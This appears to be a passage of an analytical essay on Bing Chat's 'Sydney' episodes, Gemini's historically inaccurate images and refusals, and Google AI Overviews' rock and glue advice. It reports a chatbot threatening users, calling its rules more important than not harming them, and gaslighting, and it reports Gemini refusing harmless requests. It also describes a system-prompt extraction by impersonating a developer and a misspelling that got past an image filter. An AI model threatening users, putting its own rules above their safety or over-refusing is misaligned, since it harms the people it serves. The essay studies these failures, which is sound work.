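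Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got a hostile reply with a single message. He had already got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, and had posted about them on Twitter. He then gave his name and asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. The chatbot searched for his name and found out about the leak. It called him a potential threat, said its rules were more important than not harming him, and wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The reply was probably the first of the session, because it began with "This is Bing", an introduction that the leaked instructions reserve for the start of a conversation. Von Hagen was plainly testing the chatbot, and his question introduced the choice between its rules and his safety.

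Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the stories he had read, but found that reusing the same prompts "never seems to work". He then asked about von Hagen in several small steps. The chatbot replied that the leak didn't bother it and that von Hagen seemed friendly. When Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply, it wrote several paragraphs about revenge, which vanished before he could take a screenshot. In a new session, he asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. The chatbot named this character Venom and suggested how Venom might hurt another user who had revealed the chatbot's codename. Thompson spent about two hours on these attempts and compared them to a video game in which the player starts again after every death. In the last exchange he describes, the chatbot told him that he was not a good person and that it was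 ending the conversation, after he had called it a girl and refused to apologise.

Thompson doesn't say how often he tried each prompt, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a prompt never worked. The chatbot may also have retrieved different web pages for him than for the original users. Thompson wondered whether Microsoft was updating the chatbot, and the company described daily releases.

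The *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing Chat on 16 February, two days after it took place. The conversation lasted two hours that evening and ran to about 10,000 words. Roose told Derek Thompson in *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to test the chatbot's limits himself. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose admits that he pushed it "out of its comfort zone".

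Roose writes in his column, which the *NZ Herald* reprinted, that he asked for the chatbot's codename and instructions, and it declined. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive, and then listed destructive things it might do. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney and, unprompted, that it loved him. He replied that he was happily married, and it contradicted him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and links, but then went back to declaring its love.

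These writers' evidence was that several users with different prompts and aims had received similar replies. Nobody could repeat this conversation under the five-turn limit, and none of the writers had held many long conversations on similar subjects and counted how many turned hostile or obsessive.

### Microsoft's figures and the missing denominator

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Microsoft said the tone problem "requires a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

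That may well have been true of most users, but some conversations went wrong before 15 questions. Bing threatened von Hagen after one question, and in the highlights of the *Avatar* quarrel, its accusation of wasting time came in reply to the eighth message. Another user whom Willison quotes got a long lament about lost memories by the fourth or fifth message.

When Microsoft announced the limits of five turns per session and 50 per day, it said that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. The post doesn't define "message", but even if both sides' messages count, 50 messages include 25 questions, well above the 15 at which Microsoft had seen trouble. More than 1% of conversations therefore probably reached 15 questions.

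Turning that percentage into a number of conversations requires knowing how many there were before the limit. The figure people usually have comes from a month after the launch, when Engadget's *Microsoft says Bing has crossed 100 million daily active users* reported over 45 million chats. Microsoft also reported an average of three chats per session, so a "chat" seems to be a single exchange, and the number of sessions was nearer 15 million than the 45 million conversations assumed in the earlier worked example.

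Also, only the first ten of that month's roughly 29 days came before the session limit. At a steady rate of use, about 5 million sessions would have taken place in those ten days, and 1% of that is 50,000. The real number was probably smaller, because Microsoft was still admitting people from the waiting list. Sessions were presumably also longer before the limit, so the same number of chats would have made up fewer sessions.

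The failure rate depends heavily on which of these numbers is the denominator. The table shows the rate for each one, assuming that 1,000 sessions turned hostile before the limit.

| Denominator | Approximate size | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All chats in the first month | 45 million | 1 in 45,000 |
| All sessions in the first month | 15 million | 1 in 15,000 |
| All sessions before the limit | 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
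| Sessions of 50 or more messages before the limit | 50,000 | 1 in 50 |

The 1,000 is invented, and the last row assumes that every hostile session was very long, though von Hagen's was not. But if most of the hostility occurred in long sessions, dividing by 45 million would understate the failure rate in those sessions by a factor of several hundred. The likelihood ratio of a story like Roose's depends on how many long sessions there were before 17 February. That number is not in either of Microsoft's two posts or in Engadget's report of the March figures.

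An informal remark by Microsoft suggests that the longest sessions were rare. While thanking its testers for trying unusual things, the company mentioned "a few" two-hour sessions. If it meant this literally, Roose, the journalist who published a transcript of one, had one of very few such sessions, and any of them must have had a considerable chance of going wrong. But Microsoft may have used the phrase loosely, and Roose would probably not have published the transcript if the session had been dull.

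Microsoft also reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were favourable. That figure is almost no evidence about the hostility, because hostile replies in one session out of 5,000 would not visibly change it.

### A complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen, adding "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." It called a threat to share screenshots futile and desperate.

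A Microsoft representative replied to the complaint that she was not sure she understood it and asked whether it was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The complaint attracted no wider attention until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, pointed it out on Mastodon. Willison linked to the thread the same day and recognised in it the arguing and gaslighting of the previous two weeks (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

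Gupta's complaint is valuable evidence because in November 2022 there was no famous story about Sydney for Gupta to copy or for the chatbot to retrieve. By mid-February, testers were copying each other's methods, and the chatbot could find posts about Sydney. It had looked up von Hagen before threatening him. One commenter on the forum LessWrong warned that Bing was retrieving the commenters' own remarks about Sydney, so that tests after 16 February were no longer independent of the earlier ones.

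The complaint also came from a test that drew far less public attention than the February launch. Microsoft's statement on the Indian tests doesn't include the number of testers, so nobody can calculate how often hostile replies occurred. But hostile replies in a small, obscure test are harder to attribute to a vast number of attempts than the same replies from a product with millions of users.

The thread is uncertain evidence because *Fortune* could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, and people found it because they were looking for earlier cases. Gupta may also have been talking to a different model. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, wrote on Twitter that the first version had used a model called Turing-Megatron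 and the current one used OpenAI's best model, with gradual changes in between. If the models were different, the resemblance would suggest that the cause was something the versions shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or training examples.

Parakhin first responded to the February incidents by saying that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reports that the company had spent months trying to fix aggressive replies dating back to November, which is hard to reconcile with his first account. Even if Parakhin's team had heard of no complaints, that was poor evidence of good behaviour, because the one known complaint had gone to a forum where the staff did not recognise their own product.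 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but at least one tester seems to have discovered them three months earlier.

### The argument over what "Sydney" showed

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that the screenshots revealed a serious fault in the model. He published *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. By "misaligned" he meant that the model behaved in ways its developers presumably did not want. He listed eleven examples, including von Hagen's exchange and the *Avatar* quarrel, and wrote that several were new or worse than ChatGPT's failures. He worried most that Bing might run on a larger model and that such behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. He presented this as a hypothesis,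 which could not be tested from the screenshots.

One critic of Hubinger's list argued that examples of behaviour Microsoft did not want should mostly be invented facts and sources, which surely occurred far more often than threats. Hubinger replied that he had chosen the examples because the behaviour was unwanted. Hostile examples were overrepresented, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of Bing's failures were hostile. That doesn't undermine the comparison with ChatGPT, which also invented sources but very rarely threatened anyone unprompted.

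The comparison with ChatGPT is stronger evidence than any single screenshot. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November 2022 and had far more users than Bing's new chatbot. Many of ChatGPT's users were trying hard to make it misbehave, yet Willison noted that it had produced nothing like the range of weird screenshots that Bing had in a few days. If hostile replies from either chatbot were about equally likely to reach the public, Bing's failure rate must have been much higher. Bing's testers may have been more eager to post, and each strange reply encouraged others to look for more. But those differences would have to be very large to explain why ChatGPT had fewer known hostile replies despite being used much more.

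The comments on Hubinger's post also offer limited evidence of how often the hostility occurred. One user saw a single defensive episode in about a week of using Bing Chat, mostly for ordinary searches and friendly questions. Another tried about five conversations modeled on a suggested script, in which the user claims that seeing a certain actor's name would be fatal, then discusses prompt injection (text written to override a chatbot's instructions). In most of them, Bing Chat expressed annoyance and ended the conversation.

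Even if "most" means only three out of five, a true failure rate of 15% would produce three or more hostile conversations in five less than 3% of the time. This evidence comes from an anonymous comment, not a controlled experiment, and by then the chatbot may have been retrieving posts about itself. Still, the two reports suggest that hostility was uncommon in ordinary use and common when users discussed the chatbot's rules or weaknesses. That would be consistent with both Microsoft's claim that most users would never see it and Hubinger's claim that the model had a strong tendency towards it in some situations.

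Others thought the chatbot was playing a part, and that "misaligned" was the wrong word for this. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky guessed that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, though he had no access to the chatbot and relied on tweets and articles. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads Roose's transcript as an improvised scene in which Roose asked for dark secrets and the model supplied the sort of character who has them. One LessWrong commenter wrote that many people would also become defensive if spoken to the way these users spoke to Bing.

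Whether the model is playing a part matters for predicting what it would do in other settings, though it makes no difference to the person threatened or to the failure rate. A model that imitates an offended chatbot whenever a conversation resembles a quarrel should stop when the conversation changes, while one with a lasting aim of protecting its rules should pursue that aim elsewhere too. Ben Thompson noticed that making the chatbot run a search tended to bring back the ordinary Bing, which fits imitation. But Roose's question about rakes brought it back only briefly.

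Role-play also does not explain why ChatGPT, trained on much of the same kind of text, seldom played this part. Willison and several commenters suspected that Microsoft had done too little reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. One commenter argued that the company had taken an early version of GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using sample dialogues. Another comment quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching without more training. Microsoft confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4, but the theory about its training remained an inference from the chatbot's behaviour. Commenters also suggested other explanations, including different instructions to the people who rated replies,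 and too much training rather than too little.

### Experiments on persona drift

Researchers have since studied what happens inside other models when a chatbot slips out of character. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and directions in the space of activations often correspond to recognisable traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), as described in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), found such directions from descriptions of traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues used these directions to monitor a trait, strengthen or weaken it by changing the activations, and detect shifts in character caused by fine-tuning. Their results make it more plausible that hasty fine-tuning could have given Bing's model a personality nobody at Microsoft had planned.

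Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's normal character from all the others it can play. They used three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, with five sets of instructions per character and the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies per character. Another model checked which replies were in character. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies, did the same for the model's ordinary replies, and subtracted:

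Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations when fully in other characters

The position of a new reply along this direction shows how much the model is acting as its usual assistant. In a separate analysis, the main way the characters differed from one another was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Fantastical figures were at one end and evaluators and consultants were at the other, with the default assistant close to the evaluators and consultants.

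One study of persona drift, a model's gradual move away from its trained assistant character during a conversation, used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to simulate users talking to three other models. The simulated users had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with the model under study on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. All three models under study stayed within the normal range in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy, whichever model simulated the user. None of the simulated users had instructions to break the model's safety training.

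Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings were among those that caused the most drift, along with emotional confessions and demands to describe inner experience. One simulated user complained that the model was still "hedging" about the constraints of its training. Roose and Ben Thompson sent Bing similar messages when they asked about its rules, its hidden desires and its opposite. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical advice kept the models in their assistant character. After a prompt had made Qwen play a broker of illegal information, it moved back towards that character as the user asked for ordinary explanations. This is closer to Thompson's experience with searches than to Roose's with the rake.

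Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift builds up from one turn to the next. The content of each user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the position depended mostly on the latest message. If Bing's model worked in the same way, the length of a session may have mattered less than Microsoft thought. Long sessions would then have gone wrong largely because users rarely spent them looking up facts. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from drift that builds up over turns, though, because what a user writes depends on the earlier conversation.

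Drift made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. In another test, the researchers gave the models 2,750 openings that each assigned a role, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests in turn. The further an opening had moved a model from the assistant, the more often the model tended to reply harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

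A correlation alone could not show that the position on the axis caused the harm, so the researchers intervened. They set a minimum position τ and corrected the model's activations h whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it. The formula changes the activations only when this position is below the minimum, and then only by moving them along the axis to the minimum. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

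They then replayed some staged conversations with the same user messages, this time with the correction. In one of the original conversations, a user had grown attached to Llama, which replied cautiously at first but later told the user "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". In the replay, Llama stayed friendly and also suggested that the user seek out other people.

In the conversations that Lu and colleagues describe, the models that had drifted mostly told vulnerable users what they seemed to want to hear. This is closer to Sydney's declarations of love than to its threats. Bing's chatbot also contradicted people, accused them of bad faith and told Roose that he was unhappily married. The experiments show that a model can leave its assistant character during an ordinary conversation, but they don't explain why Bing's chatbot so often turned into this particular character.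 The same question applies to cases of distress in Google's Gemini and Gemma models.

The models in the study also differ from Bing's in ways that could matter. None was among the most capable models of its time, none was searching the web, and all had gone through their developers' full training as assistants. If Microsoft did skimp on that training, its chatbot may have had only a weak assistant character to drift away from. Another study that Lu and colleagues discuss found that models lose a persona set by a system prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declines. This may apply to Bing's chatbot, which had a long system prompt describing how Sydney should behave, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of its character came from the prompt and how much from training.

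Lu and colleagues' method requires access to a model's activations, which Microsoft and OpenAI never gave to outside researchers for the 2023 model. The number of long Bing Chat sessions is also missing, and a study of simulated conversations in other models cannot provide it. The greeting in von Hagen's exchange suggests that the threat came in the model's first reply. If so, persona drift could not explain it, because there was no earlier conversation in which the model could have drifted.

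## Gemini's historically inaccurate images, February 2024

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini had a failure that people could reportedly reproduce with one short request, unlike Bing Chat's most famous conversations a year earlier, which were hard to repeat. Google had added an image generator to the chatbot at the start of the month. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, non-white Vikings and a female pope, along with refusals to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

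### Three days on X

On 20 February, Debarghya Das, an engineer who had worked at Google, complained on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He had asked for images of women from several countries, and his screenshots showed mostly non-white women. Crimmins reports in *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence of white people* that Das also warned that other users might get different results, because the replies were partly random and Google was probably experimenting.

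Other users asked for historical figures. The popular account @EndWokeness posted Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the pope, and according to Reason none of the faces were white. On 21 February, a user named John L. posted Gemini's images of German soldiers in 1943. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) explains that he had deliberately misspelled "soldier" as "Solidier" to get past Gemini's filter for Nazi images. This took some search effort, but far less than Ben Thompson's two hours with Bing.

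The pictures spread fast because they suited an existing political argument. Right-wing accounts did most of the sharing, and some presented the images as part of a plot against white people. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, posted a cartoon that labelled Gemini "Woke Racist". The *New York Post* put the story on its front page, and House Republicans reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Because the sharing was so partisan, the number of posts is poor evidence of how often Gemini failed.

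### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

Gemini passed image requests to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turns text into images. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show "a range of people", because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

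Image models learn from captioned pictures and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them, so Google had a real problem to correct. Adi Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* mentions a *Washington Post* investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced only people who appeared to be non-white.

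Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning involved. Most outsiders thought Gemini was rewriting users' requests before passing them to Imagen 2. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes the suspected method as inserting terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into the request. This was plausible because OpenAI had introduced the same technique for its DALL-E 2 image generator in July 2022.

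Some of the evidence came from Gemini itself. When a user asked about a picture of a leprechaun, the chatbot replied that it had added words for ethnicities and genders, according to The Daily Wire's *Just when you think the Google Gemini AI story can't get any*. This is weak evidence, because chatbots often make up explanations of how they work. Users also reported a test in which a request for a medieval English king ended with the words "with a sign that says". The picture showed a king holding a sign with the words "black african", which the user had not typed. This is stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce such a picture by guessing at its own instructions.

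Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear* gives a more detailed account from unnamed people close to the project. They said Gemini sent picture requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them. By their account, Google had fine-tuned that model on examples written by a third model, which worked from a diversity instruction several pages long. Google did not confirm any of this in Raghavan's post, and Pirate Wires was openly hostile to the company's diversity policies.

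A reporter did the most useful test of the mechanism with ImageFX, another Google tool that also ran on Imagen 2 but without Gemini in between. When the reporter asked it for people in medieval England, the pictures were historically plausible, according to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024). If the fault had been in Imagen 2, ImageFX should have shown it too. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, and ImageFX may have had its own settings, but the result fits Raghavan's statement that the fault came from how Google had tuned the Gemini feature.

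Experiments on other image models support the same explanation. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced a benchmark of how instructions to show diverse people affect the accuracy of historical pictures. These instructions made models misrepresent who had taken part in events. Adding relevant historical knowledge to the instructions improved the accuracy of the depicted racial groups by more than 22%.

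### How reliably the failure returned

Several journalists tried the requests themselves before Google switched the feature off.

| Tester | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crimmins | The Founding Fathers | Several white men and one man of colour |
| Crimmins | An American | A white man, an Asian woman, an Indigenous man and a Black woman |
| Robertson | The Founding Fathers | Groups of almost only white men |
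| Robertson | A US senator from the 1800s | Three women of colour and an Asian American man |
| A colleague of Robertson | A German soldier from 1943 | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |

The soldiers clearly replicate the reported errors, and so do the senators, since no woman served in the Senate until 1922. The images of the Founding Fathers were partly wrong in one test and nearly correct in the other, whereas @EndWokeness had got no white faces at all. Google may already have been changing the feature, because on 21 February it announced that it was working on a fix "immediately". Gemini's responses also varied by device, as when it refused to draw the German soldier for Robertson on a desktop computer but produced the pictures for her colleague in the mobile app.

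Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* urged scepticism about some of the users' claims, partly because its reporter couldn't replicate them. But the test it describes was run on the Thursday morning of the pause, when Gemini was refusing every request, so it isn't evidence of how Gemini had behaved on Tuesday.

None of these reports gives the number of attempts. A count would have been easy to make and very informative. Suppose a tester copies the soldier prompt from a viral post, opens ten new conversations, and gets historically wrong pictures in eight of them. If the conditional failure rate for that prompt is p, the probability of exactly eight failures is

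45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²

where 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight attempts fail. The probability is 30% if p is 80%, and about 1 in 2.7 million if p is 10%. The likelihood ratio is over 800,000. A standard 95% confidence interval for p would run from 44% to 97%, which is wide, but everything in it is a very high failure rate.

The number of people who had already searched for a bad prompt doesn't affect this calculation. The tester chose the prompt before sampling the replies, so the earlier search could not influence them. A viral screenshot is a product of the search, so the search does influence which reply it shows.

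Selection bias can return if many people run the ten-attempt test and only the most striking result is published. With a failure rate of 10% and a thousand testers, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more failures is about 1 in 2,700. With a million testers it is 31%, so the published result would be much weaker evidence. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is less than 1 in 200 million even with a million testers. A repeated test therefore remains strong evidence for nearly any realistic number of testers.

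The journalists' tests were much smaller, but they are still evidence of how often Gemini failed. If the soldier prompt failed only once in 1,000 attempts, Robertson's colleague would have had about a 1% chance of seeing the failure in ten tries. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quotes two users who described similar experiences. One had made a game of trying to get a picture of a white man and had not yet succeeded. The other asked for more historically accurate Founding Fathers and got less accurate ones. Together, the reports make it very likely that Gemini failed often on some historical requests, though they don't show whether the failure rate was 30% or 90%.

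A better figure also requires a definition of failure. B&T's *Google’s AI Image Generator Under Fire For “Historically Inaccurate” Images* (2024) points out that many non-white soldiers served in German units, including an Indian regiment, so one picture of an Indian man in German uniform isn't necessarily wrong. The error was in the proportions, so a count would need a rule such as "most of the people in the set could not have held this role". Pictures of an American woman are even harder to judge, because there is no single correct answer and Gemini shows only a few pictures at a time.

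The refusals need a stricter test because users complained that Gemini treated white people differently. One user shared a refusal to show "happy white people" and claimed that "happy black people" had worked. When Crimmins asked for a white person and then for a Black person, Gemini refused both. If Gemini randomly refused half of each kind of request, it would refuse only the request for white people in a quarter of pairs, and only the request for Black people in another quarter. Angry users would post only the first kind of pair. Showing a real difference would take repeated attempts at both requests, but the published examples are mostly single pairs.

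### A setting, a rushed launch or a political view

Google confirmed that it had built Gemini to vary the people in its pictures. The images are therefore much better evidence about Gemini than one strange reply would be, because they were the predictable result of a setting that applied to every user. But the setting was in the product around Imagen 2, so the images are weak evidence of what Imagen 2 had learned from its training data.

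It is less clear why Google released the feature in that state. The company may not have tested historical requests. These could be a small share of all picture requests, but Google hasn't published the figure. If they were one in 1,000 and 80% of them failed, 8 in 10,000 requests would fail this way overall. A tester who tried 1,000 requests chosen at random from ordinary use would then have a 45% chance of seeing no such failure, while one who asked for a pope three times would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

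Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the staff responsible "probably weren't given resources" to do the work properly in the time available. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, which suggests the earlier testing had gaps.

Pirate Wires' sources disagree, claiming that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, the tests did find the problem and Google released the feature anyway. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a long commentary on the affair, calls Google's explanation disingenuous, partly because it doesn't explain how the company could have been unaware of a failure this easy to find. The objection is fair, because if historical requests failed as often as the reports suggest, Google could have missed the problem only if nobody there had tried a handful of obvious ones.

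Many critics went further and took the pictures as a sign of the company's values. Reason described them as believing that the story was about the "woke humans" who had made the model. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson accused Google of timidity, arguing that its sensitivity to accusations of bias had led it to misrepresent history. In *inside the DEI hivemind that led to gemini's disaster* (Solana, 2024), Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, blamed a pervasive diversity culture at a leaderless company. The critics' best argument is that the errors went in one direction. A company chooses which biases to correct and which errors to check for, and those choices can reflect its politics even when nobody wanted the final result.

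The images of German soldiers count against the stronger claim that Google was deliberately rewriting history, since no progressive cause gains from Black Nazis. They look much more like the result of a rule that nobody had limited. Platformer also read the episode as a bug rather than a policy, and TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* argues that culture-war explanations overstate the company's coherence. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any group or to create inaccurate historical images. There is some evidence for this, since Gemini embarrassed Google for days and then lost a main feature, though a company would be expected to write the same thing even if it were false.

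Meta's image generator made similar mistakes. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) includes Meta's pictures of people of colour as Founding Fathers and of Asian girls in colonial America, and Ars Technica had noticed in December 2023 that Meta seemed to be adding diversity to prompts. The similarity makes an explanation specific to Google's management less convincing, but it doesn't rule out politics, because the two companies could share political attitudes as well as a technique.

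Gemini's written replies are better evidence than its pictures of whether the language model itself had a political leaning. *The Gemini Incident Continues* collects cases in which Gemini would argue for one side of a dispute but not the other. In one, it was willing to help persuade people not to have children but reluctant to make the opposite case. The post also reports retests of some cases after they had spread, in which several no longer occurred or were milder. It acknowledges that a single refusal may be a fluke and that testers should repeat the request with different wording. Its examples suggest a leaning, but they come from people who were looking for one, and the post doesn't count the topics on which Gemini treated both sides alike.

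### The return of people and later tests

In late August 2024, after about six months, Google brought back pictures of people for paying subscribers, in English first, with a new image model called Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. Free users still couldn't generate people in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that some free users gained access in early 2025.

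The affair also prompted researchers to study when a model should aim for accuracy and when for variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that one set of answers cannot score highly on both. Suppose each question has k possible groups as answers and the model picks the correct one a share a of the time. Diversity, measured from 0 (always the same group) to 1 (all groups equally often), can then be at most

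−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

The limit is 0.52 with four groups and 80% accuracy, and zero with perfect accuracy. A system that treats every request the same way must therefore lose either accuracy or variety, and Gemini lost accuracy. The limit still allows a system to be accurate about popes and varied about dog walkers if it can tell the requests apart.

In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested that ability with 60 prompts and 100 images for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", left gender and race open. The others, such as "pope" and "samurai", implied a gender or race. An automatic classifier labelled the people in the images. The researchers then measured precision, which falls when a model adds people who don't fit the prompt, and recall, which falls when it leaves out people who would fit.

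Imagen 3 had high precision and low recall. It rarely added people who didn't fit, the mistake that had embarrassed Google, but it showed too narrow a range of people when the prompt left the choice open. Most of the other models had the same pattern. Only Adobe's Firefly had a marked tendency to add people who didn't fit.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried several remedies on another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding genders and races at random made the pictures more varied but also produced inappropriate ones. They got the best results by having a language model decide which attributes a prompt left open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. If outsiders were right about Gemini, Google had used much the same technique but mistakenly applied it without checking the context.

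The classifier can make errors, and it used only two genders and four racial categories. The study's list of tested models also includes Imagen 3 but not the Gemini app. Imagen 2 had seemed to draw medieval England correctly in ImageFX while Gemini was producing images of Black Nazis, so a good result for the image model alone doesn't show that the chatbot built on it works properly. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audited a newer Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, but for gender and skin-tone bias with neutral prompts, the problem Google's original tuning was supposed to solve.

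## Google's AI Overviews and the advice to eat rocks, 2024 to 2026

On 14 May 2024, about three months after it stopped Gemini from drawing people, Google began showing users in the United States AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes at the top of a page of search results. Within about ten days, people were sharing overviews that recommended eating a small rock every day and mixing glue into pizza sauce. These answers came from web pages that the search engine had passed to the model, whereas Gemini's pictures had gone wrong because of a setting inside the product.

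### A satirical article and a forum joke

AI Overviews draws on web pages, whereas a chatbot without web access can answer only from what it learned in training. The search engine first finds pages that seem relevant, and a customised language model then summarises them and links to them. Liz Reid, a vice president at Google, wrote in the blog post *AI Overviews* (30 May 2024) that the feature should show only information that the top web results support, and that it therefore seldom made things up. She attributed most of its errors to misreading the query or the language of a page, or to a lack of good information.

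The rock advice began as an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. ResFrac, which makes software for the fracking industry, reprinted it on its website in 2021 because the article's photograph showed a geophysicist who advises the company. According to VERIFY's *AI-generated search results aren’t always accurate. Here’s how to avoid getting duped*, Google's search results presented the reprint as a page from a geology website. ResFrac later added a note to the page welcoming its "AI visitors".

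Reid attributed this to a "data void", a subject on which the web has little high-quality content. Hardly anyone has written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the overview had little to draw on except the joke. It summarised that source accurately and so gave absurd advice.

The glue answer appeared in response to a search about cheese not sticking to pizza, which is not a data void, since the web has plenty of sound advice on it. Walker (2024), in *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview*, a page on the meme website Know Your Meme, reproduces the overview beside an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. Both recommend adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce for extra "tackiness". The overview listed this joke alongside sensible tips such as letting the pizza cool.

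Another overview said the United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. One of its sources was an academic book with a chapter called "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", which discusses the false claim without endorsing it. Google told VERIFY that its systems had misunderstood the chapter's title.

These answers suggest that the model tends to repeat what a retrieved page contains without recognising a joke or a rhetorical question. They do not show that it had learned from its training that rocks are food. Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs". The three sources were a satire, a forum comment and a scholarly book, so the fault was not confined to one bad website.

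### How rare the questions were

Google's main defence was that people had gone looking for errors. Reid wrote that the company had seen "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. She cited Google Trends, a public tool that charts the popularity of searches. It shows very low volumes as zero, so it can't distinguish a few searches from none, but her claim is easy to believe. The rock answer is therefore almost no evidence of how often ordinary searches produced bad answers.

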